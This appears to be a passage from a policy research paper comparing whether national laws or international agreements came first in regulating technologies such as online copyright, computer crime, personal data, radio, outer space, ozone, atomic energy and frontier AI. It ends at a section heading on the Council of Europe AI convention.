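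Delegates from more than 160 countries attended the December conference and adopted two treaties on the 20th. Article 11 of the Copyright Treaty requires members to provide "adequate and effective legal protection" against circumvention, and Article 12 requires remedies for tampering with the information attached to works. The treaty also gives authors the right to authorize online access to their works.

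The Americans and their allies got only part of what they wanted. Telephone companies and internet providers objected to a draft article that would have applied copyright to temporary copies inside computers, and the conference dropped it. Under a separate statement, merely supplying cables or modems is not an infringement. Delegates also postponed a third treaty, on databases. The rule on circumvention was much more general than the American bills and left the details to each country.

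The United States signed the treaties in April 1997, and in July Clinton sent them to the Senate with recommendations for a law to carry them out. In 1995 Congress could let the proposals die without consequences abroad, but by 1998 rejecting them would have meant staying out of treaties that the United States had proposed and signed.

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 1998, and the Senate approved the WIPO treaties the same month. *Copyright Legislation for the "Digital Millennium"* (Ginsburg, 1999) explains that the Act carries out Articles 11 and 12 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty. It bans both circumventing the technology that controls access to a work and selling tools made for that purpose.

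The DMCA also contains rules that the treaties did not require. An internet company that stores users' files is not liable for damages when users infringe copyright if it meets certain conditions, including removing material when a copyright owner notifies it. Telephone and internet companies won this protection by lobbying. At a conference in 2013, Lehman said that a 12-page proposal had grown into a statute of more than 60 pages, and that the protection for internet companies was not what he had intended.

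According to Tushnet's conference notes, *DMCA conference* (2013), Lehman also agreed with the old accusation that he had deliberately gone around Congress. He added that the problem was international too, since the internet crosses borders and most of America's trading partners had no equally broad distribution right. This is a fair point, and it means the treaty was more than a way around Congress. But the 1996 interview shows that he had the domestic use of a treaty in mind before the treaty conference met.

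Supporters of the American law could cite the treaties in its favor, but the treaties did not determine its content. Canada signed the same treaties and consulted for years. In 2005 its government introduced a bill that differed from the American approach in several important respects, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Slouching Toward WIPO* (2006). That bill never passed, and Parliament did not implement the treaties until 2012.

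The Copyright Treaty needed 30 ratifications and did not take effect until 6 March 2002. Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, two years after the treaty was adopted but four years before it bound any country. A researcher who compared only binding laws would conclude that the United States acted first, and would miss that Congress was implementing the treaty.

Eight years before the treaty, Britain's Copyright Act of 1988 restricted the sale of devices for defeating copy protection on electronic works. If any country's law counts, then, national rules on circumvention came first. International rules still came first in the United States and for the treaty's wider package of online rights.

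### Computer crime

Sweden's Data Act of 1973 made it a crime to access or alter computer records unlawfully. The first American federal law on computer crime, passed in 1984, was narrow, and Congress extended it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. That Act covered computers used by the government or banks, and offences involving computers in more than one state. It punished breaking in to commit fraud, damaging data, and trading in stolen passwords.

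Britain legislated against hacking after a prosecution failed. Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold had broken into Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom, and reached the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, but in 1988 the House of Lords confirmed that the forgery law did not cover what they had done. The Computer Misuse Act of 1990 then created three offences: unauthorised access, unauthorised access to commit another crime, and unauthorised modification of a computer's contents.

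International work had already begun by then. In 1989 the Council of Europe issued a non-binding recommendation listing computer offences that its members should have in their laws. It came three years after the American Act and one year before the British one. The British Act had domestic causes, so its later date alone is not evidence that the recommendation influenced it.

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004. Members must criminalize certain acts, including illegal access, interception of data, interference with computers, and computer fraud. Their police must have powers to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and each country must keep a contact point open day and night for requests from abroad. The United States helped negotiate the Convention and joined it in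 2006.

A country that already had a computer crime law could join the Convention after fairly small changes, while countries without one had to write it first. So the Convention followed national law in some countries and preceded it in others. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, and the newest include countries far from Europe, such as Papua New Guinea, Rwanda and New Zealand.

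Russia never joined the Budapest Convention and pressed for a UN treaty instead. The UN General Assembly adopted one on 24 December 2024, and the signing ceremony took place in Hanoi the following October. Like the Budapest Convention, the UN convention requires members to create computer offences and share electronic evidence. Its rules on sharing evidence also cover other serious crimes.

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The three countries, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, ratified it between February and April 2026, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. The signatories include Britain, China and Russia,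 as well as India, Indonesia and Norway, which signed in September 2026. The United States has not signed.

Even after a country ratifies the convention, much of its effect there depends on national law. Viet Nam declared that the convention does not apply directly in the country and that it will carry out the terms through its own legal system. Qatar excluded three articles that it considers contrary to Islamic law and its national values.

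The conference of member states that will review the UN Cybercrime Convention does not yet have rules of procedure. Negotiators failed to agree on them in January 2026, mainly because they disputed how far civil society groups could take part. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments are already proposing additions to the convention. China wants a new offence of deliberately spreading false information with AI, and Russia's longer list includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences.

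The Budapest Convention seems too broad to class as regional, since it has 82 members on several continents. The Paris Convention had far fewer when it took effect, and it is counted as general in this comparison. If the Budapest Convention were classed as regional, there would still be no worldwide treaty in force, 40 years after the American Act.

### Personal data

The West German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in October 1970. It covered the files of the state's own authorities and created an independent commissioner to watch over them. Like Connecticut's aviation law, it was not a national rule.

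Sweden passed the first national data protection law in May 1973. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed permission from a new Data Inspection Board, which could set conditions on what the register contained. The United States regulated federal agencies' files in 1974, and West Germany and France passed broader laws in 1977 and 1978.

International principles followed the Swedish law by only four months. In September 1973 the Council of Europe's ministers adopted a resolution on private companies' data banks, and a year later they adopted another on public ones. The Council's parliamentary assembly had asked for work on the subject in 1968, before even Hesse had acted, so the national and international efforts ran in parallel.

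By the late 1970s differences between national data protection laws had become an international problem. A country that protected its citizens' data had little reason to let companies send it to a country that did not, and governments worried that restricting these transfers would hurt trade. In September 1980 the OECD adopted non-binding Guidelines that addressed both concerns. Under their eight principles, an organisation should, for instance, collect data lawfully, state its purpose, keep it accurate and secure, and let people see and correct what it holds about them. Governments should also avoid creating needless obstacles to data crossing borders.

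The Council of Europe turned similar principles into a treaty, Convention 108, which opened for signature in January 1981 and took effect in October 1985. A country that joined had to put the principles into its own law by the time the treaty took effect there. In return, other countries in the treaty could not normally block data transfers to it on privacy grounds alone.

Britain had no general data protection law when it signed the Convention in 1981. An official committee had proposed a data protection authority in 1978, but the government had not acted. British companies now feared that countries with data laws would stop sending them data. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 1984, partly so that Britain could ratify the Convention. The Act required organisations that held personal data on computers to register with a new official and follow eight principles, most of them from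 the Convention. Britain ratified in 1987.

The pressure on Britain resembles the cross-border pressure Seyer describes in aviation. Canada's exemptions spared the United States most of that pressure, but Britain couldn't count on similar exemptions.

The British Act took legal force a year before Convention 108 did, but it was based on the Convention, which Britain had signed three years before the Act. Sweden's law, by contrast, probably influenced the Convention, since the drafters could draw on it and several other countries' laws.

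Data protection has since spread mainly through national laws and the law of the European Union, which counts as national here. There is still no UN treaty on it, and the 2025 review merely noted that a UN working group was discussing how to govern data.

### Results by subject

The table applies the three tests to each subject. Each row uses the earliest national rule or body described above, except the copyright row, which covers only the United States. The row on users' posts includes only rules on when companies are liable.

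| Subject | Any-rule | Binding-law | Working-body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | US agreement 1993, memorandum 1997: national leads by 4 years | US statute 1999, no general treaty | US science agency's oversight 1993, ICANN 1998: national leads by 5 years |
| Users' posts | Section 230 in 1996, European declaration 2003: national leads by 7 years | Section 230 in 1996, North American trade agreement 2020: national leads by 24 years | Singapore's regulator 1996, no international body |
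| Copyright (US) | WIPO treaties 1996, DMCA 1998: international leads by 2 years | DMCA 1998, Copyright Treaty in force 2002: national leads by 4 years | First official exemptions from the DMCA 2000, treaty assembly 2002: national leads by 2 years |
| Computer crime | Swedish Act 1973, European recommendation 1989: national leads by 16 years | Swedish Act 1973, Budapest Convention in force 2004: national leads by 31 years | US Justice Department unit 1991, Budapest committee 2006: national leads by 15 years |
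| Personal data | Swedish Act and European resolution both 1973: national leads by 4 months | Swedish Act 1973, Convention 108 in force 1985: national leads by 12 years | Swedish board 1973, Convention 108 committee by 1986: national leads by 13 years |

National law comes first on the binding-law test in all four subjects that have a binding international rule. This is partly because of the test itself, since treaties aren't binding until enough countries ratify them. For copyright, ratification took more than five years, and without that delay the international rule would have come first.

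The lead is much shorter if we count rules of any kind. It is seven years or less in every subject except computer crime, where it is sixteen years counting from the Swedish Act and three counting from the American Act of 1986.

The working-body results are the least certain, because ICANN is hard to classify as national or international. It had an international task and a committee of governments from the start, but it worked under an American contract until 2016. If it counts as American for those years, the first international institution for names and addresses is the Internet Governance Forum of 2006, and the national lead is thirteen years instead of five. The UN's decision to make the forum permanent does not change that date.

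## What decides whether rules begin at home or abroad?

European countries had national rules on civil flying before the first general treaty. National rules also came first on laboratory safety and most internet subjects, but American law on flying and online copyright followed international texts. Each order has several possible explanations. Each explanation also predicts other things, such as who will ask for a treaty and what it will contain, so the explanations can be tested against other technologies.

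### Reasons to expect national rules first

A new technology usually hurts people in a particular place, where police, courts and a legislature already have authority. If accidents explain why national rules come first, the first law should come soon after an accident and deal with the same kind of harm. One example is the British flying Act of 1911, which Parliament passed after a fatal crash in Paris and low flying over a crowd.

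Enforcement is another possible reason. Normally only a state can fine a company, close a laboratory or imprison a pilot, and most treaties rely on national authorities to do these things. If so, national rules should come first on the binding-law and working-body tests. Enforcement gives no basis for predicting who will issue the first declaration or guideline, because nobody has to enforce those.

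Governments may also want experience before they commit. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) recalls David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma. A new technology is easy to control at first, but governments know too little about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time they know enough, control has become difficult and expensive. The dilemma affects national and international rules alike, so it favours national rules only if they are easier to correct. They usually are, because a ministry can amend its own regulation without the consent of dozens of other governments. If governments experiment at home first, later treaties will probably take much of their detail from national practice.

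Companies can turn a national rule into an international one. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre studied when the United States tries to make other countries adopt its environmental laws, using cases involving endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries. *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, Stevis's review of her book of the same name, describes her argument as having two stages. In the first, the United States tries only when environmental groups and the regulated industry both want it to. The environmentalists want more protection, and the companies want their foreign competitors to bear the same costs.

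DeSombre calls such partners "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The names come from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers because the laws brought them customers. Neither group got an attempt started without the other in any of the cases.

In the second stage, other countries decide whether to agree. DeSombre found that they mostly agreed when the United States could credibly threaten to shut them out of a market it dominated. Respect for rules that many states had negotiated made little difference. Protecting the ozone layer was the greatest success, and the attempt to make other countries regulate tuna fishing in their own waters failed. On this theory, companies already under strict national rules would be among those asking for a treaty.

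Bach and Newman (2008), in *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*, add that it matters which country builds a capable regulator first. They define a capable regulator as one with enough expert staff, legal powers to punish, and central authority over the market. If only one large market has such a regulator, it tends to impose its rules on foreign producers. If several do, the regulators can cooperate, and if none does, companies have to work out the rules among themselves.

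In both industries studied, medicines and cosmetics, domestic rules came first. The United States passed its Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, and its regulator later inspected factories abroad that made drugs for Americans. American, European and Japanese regulators began to harmonise their testing requirements only in the 1990s, and had agreed on nearly sixty guidelines by 2003. In cosmetics, the United States left most regulation to the industry, while the European Union listed permitted and banned ingredients. Ten Southeast Asian countries essentially copied the European rules in 2003. The theory therefore explains both why international rules come later and who will have most influence over them.

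### Reasons to expect international rules first

Some activities barely work unless people in different countries follow the same rules. A ship's radio is little use if the nearest coastal station refuses its messages or other transmitters drown them out. In such cases, an international agreement is likely to come early and consist mostly of technical rules, and a country that stays out is likely to notice the disadvantages soon.

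In places that belong to no state, such as the high seas and outer space, governments may need to agree whose law applies before they can usefully pass any. National laws should then come after the treaty and carry it out.

International organisations can also persuade governments to regulate things they would otherwise have left alone. Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, studied why states set up national bodies to direct science policy. If states created these bodies because they needed them, countries with more scientists, money or military research should have acted first. Finnemore found no such pattern. The Congo created a national research council in 1963, when it reported having nine scientists in research jobs.

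The adopting countries had all been in contact with UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, which had begun promoting such bodies. In Lebanon, a UNESCO official drafted a law that would give the new council a minimum share of the state budget. Where local officials wrote the law, their documents nearly always cited a UNESCO regional conference as the reason for acting.

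Finnemore worked mainly in UNESCO's archives and acknowledges that this could exaggerate the organisation's role. Britain created its science body in 1915–16, three decades before UNESCO existed, so the theory explains why many countries followed in a short period better than it explains where the idea came from. Science councils are also not regulators, and a government may find it easier to create one than to restrict an industry.

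### Theories that predict no fixed order

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, answers "Both, sometimes" to the question of whether domestic politics drives international relations or the reverse. He describes international negotiation as a game on two boards. A government bargains with other governments on one board and with its own legislature, ministries and interest groups on the other. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements that people at home would accept. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

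A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also makes the negotiator easier to pressure into concessions. A negotiator whose legislature will accept very little can truthfully refuse to concede more. This gives a government a reason to legislate before it negotiates. British officials reasoned similarly when they drafted their air navigation bill in 1910.

Governments can also benefit from negotiating internationally first. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted. Putnam argues that foreign pressure let these minorities win, and that the pressure would have failed without their support. The American officials who took their stalled copyright proposals to Geneva used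 the same method. Under Putnam's theory, either national or international rules can come first, depending on whether the more obstructive opponents are at home or abroad.

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes how rules made in one place can spread abroad without an international rule. A company that wants to sell in the European Union must follow EU rules, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make separate versions of a product. Bradford calls this the "Brussels Effect". It requires a large market, a capable regulator and a preference for strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and running different versions in different markets must be impractical for companies.

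Companies that have already adjusted may then press their own governments to adopt the European rule, so that local competitors have to follow it too. This is close to DeSombre's argument, except that foreign companies press for the rule and nobody has to threaten sanctions. Where the Brussels Effect is strong, there may never be a treaty whose date we could compare with the first domestic law.

### Radio: a treaty that the US Senate ignored

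Radio looks like the best case for the argument from shared rules. In its early years the Marconi company generally refused to exchange messages with stations that used rival equipment. After a preliminary conference in 1903, thirty countries met in Berlin in October 1906 and signed the first radio convention. According to ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)*, the countries required government licences for ship stations and gave priority to the SOS distress signal. A supplementary agreement obliged ships to communicate with each other whatever system they used. The *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1906) lists six countries that stayed out of this agreement, including Britain and Italy.

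UK Parliament's *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* gives 1 July 1908 as the date the main treaty took effect. Britain had deposited its ratification in Berlin the day before, according to His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909).

The United States helped write the convention, but the Senate did not approve it in 1908. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, blames commercial and amateur opposition. One manufacturer, the National Electric Signaling Company, later told a congressional subcommittee that the Berlin rules would have prevented important improvements, and asked "to be let alone".

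In January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with another ship in fog off Nantucket. Its radio operator called for help, and rescuers transferred about 1,650 people from the two ships, with only six reported lost. The first American radio law followed in June 1910, when Congress required larger ocean-going passenger ships to carry a radio and a skilled operator. The law did not make companies accept each other's messages or address interference, which it made worse by putting more transmitters on the air.

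The next radio conference was due to meet in London in June 1912. Because the United States had not ratified the Berlin treaty, the members withdrew its invitation. A Senate committee hurriedly took up the treaty again on 21 February, and the Senate approved it in early April. In August Congress passed the Radio Act, which required stations to have federal licences and included rules based on the treaty.

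In Putnam's terms, the withdrawn invitation made rejection less attractive, so senators became willing to accept a treaty they had ignored for years. But Howeth also says the elections of 1910 had weakened the business interests that opposed regulation. President Taft called the new Congress into special session in April 1911 to deal with trade with Canada. Its first regular session began that December, at about the time of the dispute over the invitation, so the two causes are hard to separate.

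Britain's Parliament, by contrast, required licences for wireless stations in 1904, two years before the Berlin convention. Governments met so early because they needed shared rules, but that need did not stop Britain from legislating first.

### Outer space: rules before there was anyone to license

In December 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. Under one principle, states were responsible for their national activities there, and private activities needed a state's authorisation and continuing supervision. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October, made this binding.

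Laws on licensing launches came after the treaty. Norway passed a short one in 1969, followed by Sweden in 1982, the United States in 1984 and Britain in 1986. These laws gave governments a way to carry out their duty under the treaty, so here the international rule came first and shaped the national ones. The United States had passed space laws before the treaty, but they created the space agency NASA and organised a satellite communications company, and did not set up licensing for private launches.

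The absence of territory in space only partly explains this. Every rocket launches from Earth, usually from a state's territory, and that state could have required a licence from the beginning. States had little reason to, because governments did almost all the launching. When a Texas company launched a private rocket in 1982, American officials had to regulate it under older laws, including the one on arms exports. Congress passed a licensing law two years later.

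Political choice also played a part. Chesterman discusses a book by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, which credits Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with balancing national defence against international cooperation. Harding's account offers a possible reason why two rivals agreed so soon, which the lack of territory doesn't explain.

### Ozone: how American companies came to want a treaty

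Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that these gases drift up and destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet seen this happen. In 1978 American agencies banned CFCs from most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted before there was a global agreement.

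The first treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, only required members to take "appropriate" measures, without specifying them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and members later changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996.

In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) argues that earlier American rules strongly influenced industry's role. American producers expected Congress to restrict CFCs further and did not want to bear the costs while foreign competitors escaped them. During the negotiations, both their trade association and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, called for international rules. Such rules would also create customers abroad for companies developing substitutes.

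The 1978 ban was only part of the cause of this result. DuPont had found substitutes for use in spray cans in the 1970s, but it stopped looking for others at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, during talks on the Protocol. So companies responded at least as much to the American and international rules they expected as to the ban already in place.

The Protocol in turn influenced later American law. In 1990 the United States began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals at $1.37 a pound, multiplied by how much damage each one does relative to a standard CFC. By 1995 the base rate was $5.35. DeSombre thinks Congress would probably not have introduced the tax without the Protocol.

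The ozone case fits DeSombre's theory very well, as expected, since it is one of the cases the theory is based on. Accidents don't explain the American ban, which came before any damage had been observed. The Brussels Effect would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer, because a manufacturer could sell CFC-free spray cans in America and ordinary ones elsewhere, and the gas from the ordinary ones would still reach the ozone layer.

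### Atomic energy: an early declaration and a late agency

The United States, Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration on atomic energy on 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima. They proposed a UN commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons and limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution.

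President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave the American government a monopoly over the materials for making bombs and put a new civilian commission in charge.

One provision of the Act shows the declaration's influence. The three governments had offered to share information on industrial uses once there were "effective enforceable safeguards" against military use. The Act prohibited such exchanges until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed. Congress copied the condition almost word for word but turned an offer to share into a ban that also applied to Britain and Canada.

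The UN commission first met in June 1946. The United States proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest, with no veto over punishing violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and would not give up the veto. The talks failed, and no permanent agency existed until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1957. The IAEA had a much smaller task than the authority in the American plan. It promoted civilian uses of atomic energy and checked that countries did not divert the material it supervised to weapons, but it did not own or run atomic plants.

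The IAEA, founded eleven years after the Act, was a different institution from the one governments had first discussed, so the gap was not simply a delay. American law was also incomplete in 1946. As Belfield points out, governments have built up domestic rules on nuclear power gradually over about seventy years.

The difficulty of enforcement explains why the declaration led to nothing binding, but not why it came so early. It probably came early mainly because three wartime partners shared a secret and wanted to decide together what to do with it. The United States and Britain had already agreed secretly at Quebec in 1943 that neither would use the bomb without the other's consent. If that agreement counts, international rules on atomic energy began three years before the American Act.

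### The results under the three tests

The table uses American dates for the national rules, so that the four technologies are comparable.

| Technology | Any-rule | Binding-law | Working-body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Berlin convention signed 1906, Radio Act 1912: international leads by 6 years | Convention in force 1908, Radio Act 1912: international leads by 4 years | International telegraph bureau's radio work 1908, US radio inspectors 1911: international leads by 3 years |
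| Outer space | UN declaration 1963, US launch licensing law 1984: international leads by 21 years | Treaty in force 1967, US law 1984: international leads by 17 years | UN space committee 1959, US licensing office 1984: international leads by 25 years |
| Ozone | US aerosol ban 1978, Montreal Protocol signed 1987: national leads by 9 years | US ban 1978, Protocol in force 1989: national leads by 11 years | US agencies 1978, first meeting of Protocol members 1989: national leads by 11 years |
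| Atomic energy | Declaration 1945, US Act 1946: international leads by 1 year | US Act 1946, IAEA statute in force 1957: national leads by 11 years | UN commission June 1946, US commission autumn 1946: international leads by months |

Some entries depend on which rules are counted. Counting the American radio law of 1910 would shorten the international lead to four years on the any-rule test and two on the binding-law test, but that law covered equipment on ships, not the use of the airwaves. Counting ozone rules from the Vienna Convention would take two years off the first national lead. In 1977, UNEP, the UN's environment programme, convened a meeting that agreed on a plan for ozone research, but the plan did not restrict CFCs, so it isn't comparable with the American ban.

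The comparison of working bodies is least meaningful for atomic energy. The UN commission of 1946 could only make proposals, and if the IAEA counts as the first real international institution, the US Atomic Energy Commission was created eleven years earlier. The UN space committee could not license anyone either, and no international agency licenses launches today.

### How the choice of cases biases a count

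On the any-rule test, international rules came first in three of the four technologies when compared with American rules, but only in outer space when compared with the earliest rules of any country. Britain's radio law came two years before the Berlin convention, and France created an atomic energy commission by decree in October 1945, four weeks before the three-power declaration. In outer space, Norway's law reduces the international lead from 21 years to six. Counting the draft principles from the 1903 radio conference, or the Quebec agreement, would change the results again.

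These four technologies are useful here because national rules came first for some and international rules for others, so the tally doesn't measure how often each order occurs. Choosing ozone, medicines, cosmetics and recombinant DNA instead would make it look almost inevitable that national rules come first. The tally also depends on whether the internet counts as one technology or five.

The theorists also chose cases that suited their questions. DeSombre began with American laws and looked at what happened when the United States promoted them abroad, so the sample could not include a treaty that came before any American law. Stevis reports DeSombre's warning that the study tends to pick up disputed cases, and so may understate how often countries adopt a rule simply because it helps them. Stevis also doubts that the experience of a dominant country applies to weaker ones, which more often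 have to adjust to others' rules. Finnemore, by contrast, chose a subject on which an international organisation had campaigned.

Lists of precedents have a similar problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews only international agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, so it leaves out any such technology that has no international agreement. Harding's book covers the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and goes back only to the Second World War. Chesterman calls this cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and it excludes the radio convention of 1906 and the Paris Convention.

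Leaving out technologies without a treaty distorts the average gap as well. Suppose ten technologies have national rules. Five got a treaty after ten years, and the other five still have none after forty. Averaging only the completed gaps gives ten years, but the true average is at least 25 years because the other gaps are still growing. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they have standard methods for including those patients.

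A systematic survey would start with a list of technologies drawn up for another purpose, then record the first rule of each kind for each technology, including those with no treaty. Finnemore's study is the closest in method. It compares when many states adopted the same institution and tests whether their circumstances explain the timing, but it covers only one institution. DeSombre covers three areas of policy, and Bach and Newman cover two industries. Their work can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

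### Which explanation fits best?

International rules do depend on national governments to carry them out, as the enforcement argument holds. The Berlin convention relied on governments to license radio stations, the space treaty relies on them to authorise launches, and the Montreal Protocol leaves each member to decide how to cut its use of CFCs. But this does not always mean that national rules come first. The radio and space treaties both took effect before the American laws that carried them out, because a government can promise to supervise an activity before it has a law for doing so.

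Each of the other explanations fits some of the cases. An accident led to the American radio law of 1910, and the need for shared rules led to the Berlin convention. Regulated companies helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. None of these explains the order in which national and international rules emerged for outer space or atomic energy.

Who carries out an activity may better predict whether national or international rules come first. When governments do it themselves, they can negotiate about their own conduct without first licensing anyone. This fits outer space, the atomic declaration and the 1898 agreement on military balloons. When companies or private people do it, they can harm or annoy their neighbours, and some legislature usually reacts before dozens of governments can agree. This fits civil flying, laboratory research outside government, spray cans and British radio.

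This explanation predicts an early international statement on atomic energy but not the eleven-year wait for an agency, which had more to do with the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. It also explains American copyright law poorly, since the treaty came first even though private companies were the main users. Putnam's theory explains that case better, because officials used negotiations abroad to get around opposition at home.

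The explanation also comes from looking back at a few cases, so it needs testing on technologies that did not suggest it, such as in vitro fertilisation. Clinics and their patients carry it out, so national rules should have come first, and they did. Britain passed a law regulating it in 1990, seven years before European governments signed a convention that limits some of its uses. This is only weak support, because the arguments from enforcement and experience imply the same order. A better test would be a technology that private companies use and that cannot work without shared rules, because the explanations imply different orders for it. Radio is such a technology, but the order differed between Britain and the United States.

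## Did AI governance begin with international declarations?

The best-known dates suggest that international declarations on AI came before national rules. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's governor signed the first American state law on such models nearly two years later, on 29 September 2025, and Congress still hasn't passed a federal one. If the order depends on who carries out an activity, national rules should have come first, because private companies build most advanced AI.

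Some national rules predate the Bletchley Declaration. China regulated generative AI in the summer of 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order covering the most capable models two days before governments agreed to the declaration. Whether AI reversed the national-first order therefore depends on which national rules count and whether it is fair to compare a declaration with a statute.

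### The main instruments, 2019–2026

The table gives the date on which governments adopted, signed or issued each instrument. "State" means a single US state.

| Date | Instrument | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | OECD principles on AI | International | Soft |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | International | Soft |
| 31 December 2021 | China's rules on recommendation algorithms | National | Binding from March 2022 |
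| 25 November 2022 | China's rules on synthetic media | National | Binding from January 2023 |
| 10 July 2023 | China's measures on generative AI | National | Binding from August 2023 |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments by seven companies | National | Soft |
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | National | Binding, revoked 20 January 2025 |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 code of conduct for advanced AI | International | Soft |
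| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | International | Soft |
| 17 May 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | International | Treaty, not in force |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and company commitments | International | Soft |
| 13 June 2024 | EU AI Act | EU | Binding, in force August 2024 |
| 21 January 2025 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | National | Binding from January 2026 |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris summit statement | International | Soft |
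| 26 August 2025 | UN resolution on a scientific panel and global dialogue | International | Creates two bodies, no rules for AI |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | State | Binding from January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | State | Binding from January 2027 |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | International | Soft |
| 2 June 2026 | US order on frontier models | National | Voluntary for companies |
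| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | State | Binding from January 2027 |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | International | Soft |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | International | Soft |
| 23 November 2026 | UN Secretary-General's appeal | International | Request to governments |
| December 2026 | Frontier AI bills in the US Congress | National | Not law |

### General principles and China's first rules

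Under the OECD principles, organisations should respect human rights, tell people when they are dealing with AI, keep their systems secure and be accountable for how those systems work. Governments that adhere to the principles take on no legal duties. UNESCO's recommendation covers more topics, including education and the environment, and says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 UNESCO members adopted it, but the United States was not a member at the time.

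Governments had issued other texts on AI before the OECD's. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a "common vision" for AI in Charlevoix, Canada, in June 2018. Singapore published a model framework for companies in January 2019. A Canadian directive began to apply in April 2019 to federal departments that used automated systems to make decisions about people.

China then made binding rules for companies. The rules on recommendation algorithms let people turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Companies whose services can sway public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. The 2022 rules on synthetic media require labels on realistic fakes.

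The generative AI measures of July 2023 apply to services open to the Chinese public. A provider must train its models on lawfully obtained data and is responsible for the content they produce. If the service can sway public opinion, it needs a security assessment. The measures don't apply to models used only for research or within a company, however capable. They therefore covered China's strongest public chatbots without being aimed at frontier developers.

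### The week of the Bletchley summit

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their most powerful new models before release. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, used a Cold War law on defence production to make reporting mandatory. It told the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Companies had to start reporting early in 2024, but a permanent regulation that the department proposed that September never became final.

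According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley declaration on 1 November. The G7 had already published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on the same day as the order, so the declaration was not the first international text on frontier AI either.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some dangerous specialised systems. It warns of potentially catastrophic harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration requires nothing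 of companies, and its only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024.

The declaration also leaves regulation to national governments. Each country is to build its own risk-based policies, and the governments accept that these may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

The next day, a smaller group went a little further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. China, which had joined the declaration, was not in this group.

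Later summits did not make these promises binding. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a broader statement about inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign. The declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later was also voluntary.

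### The Council of Europe convention

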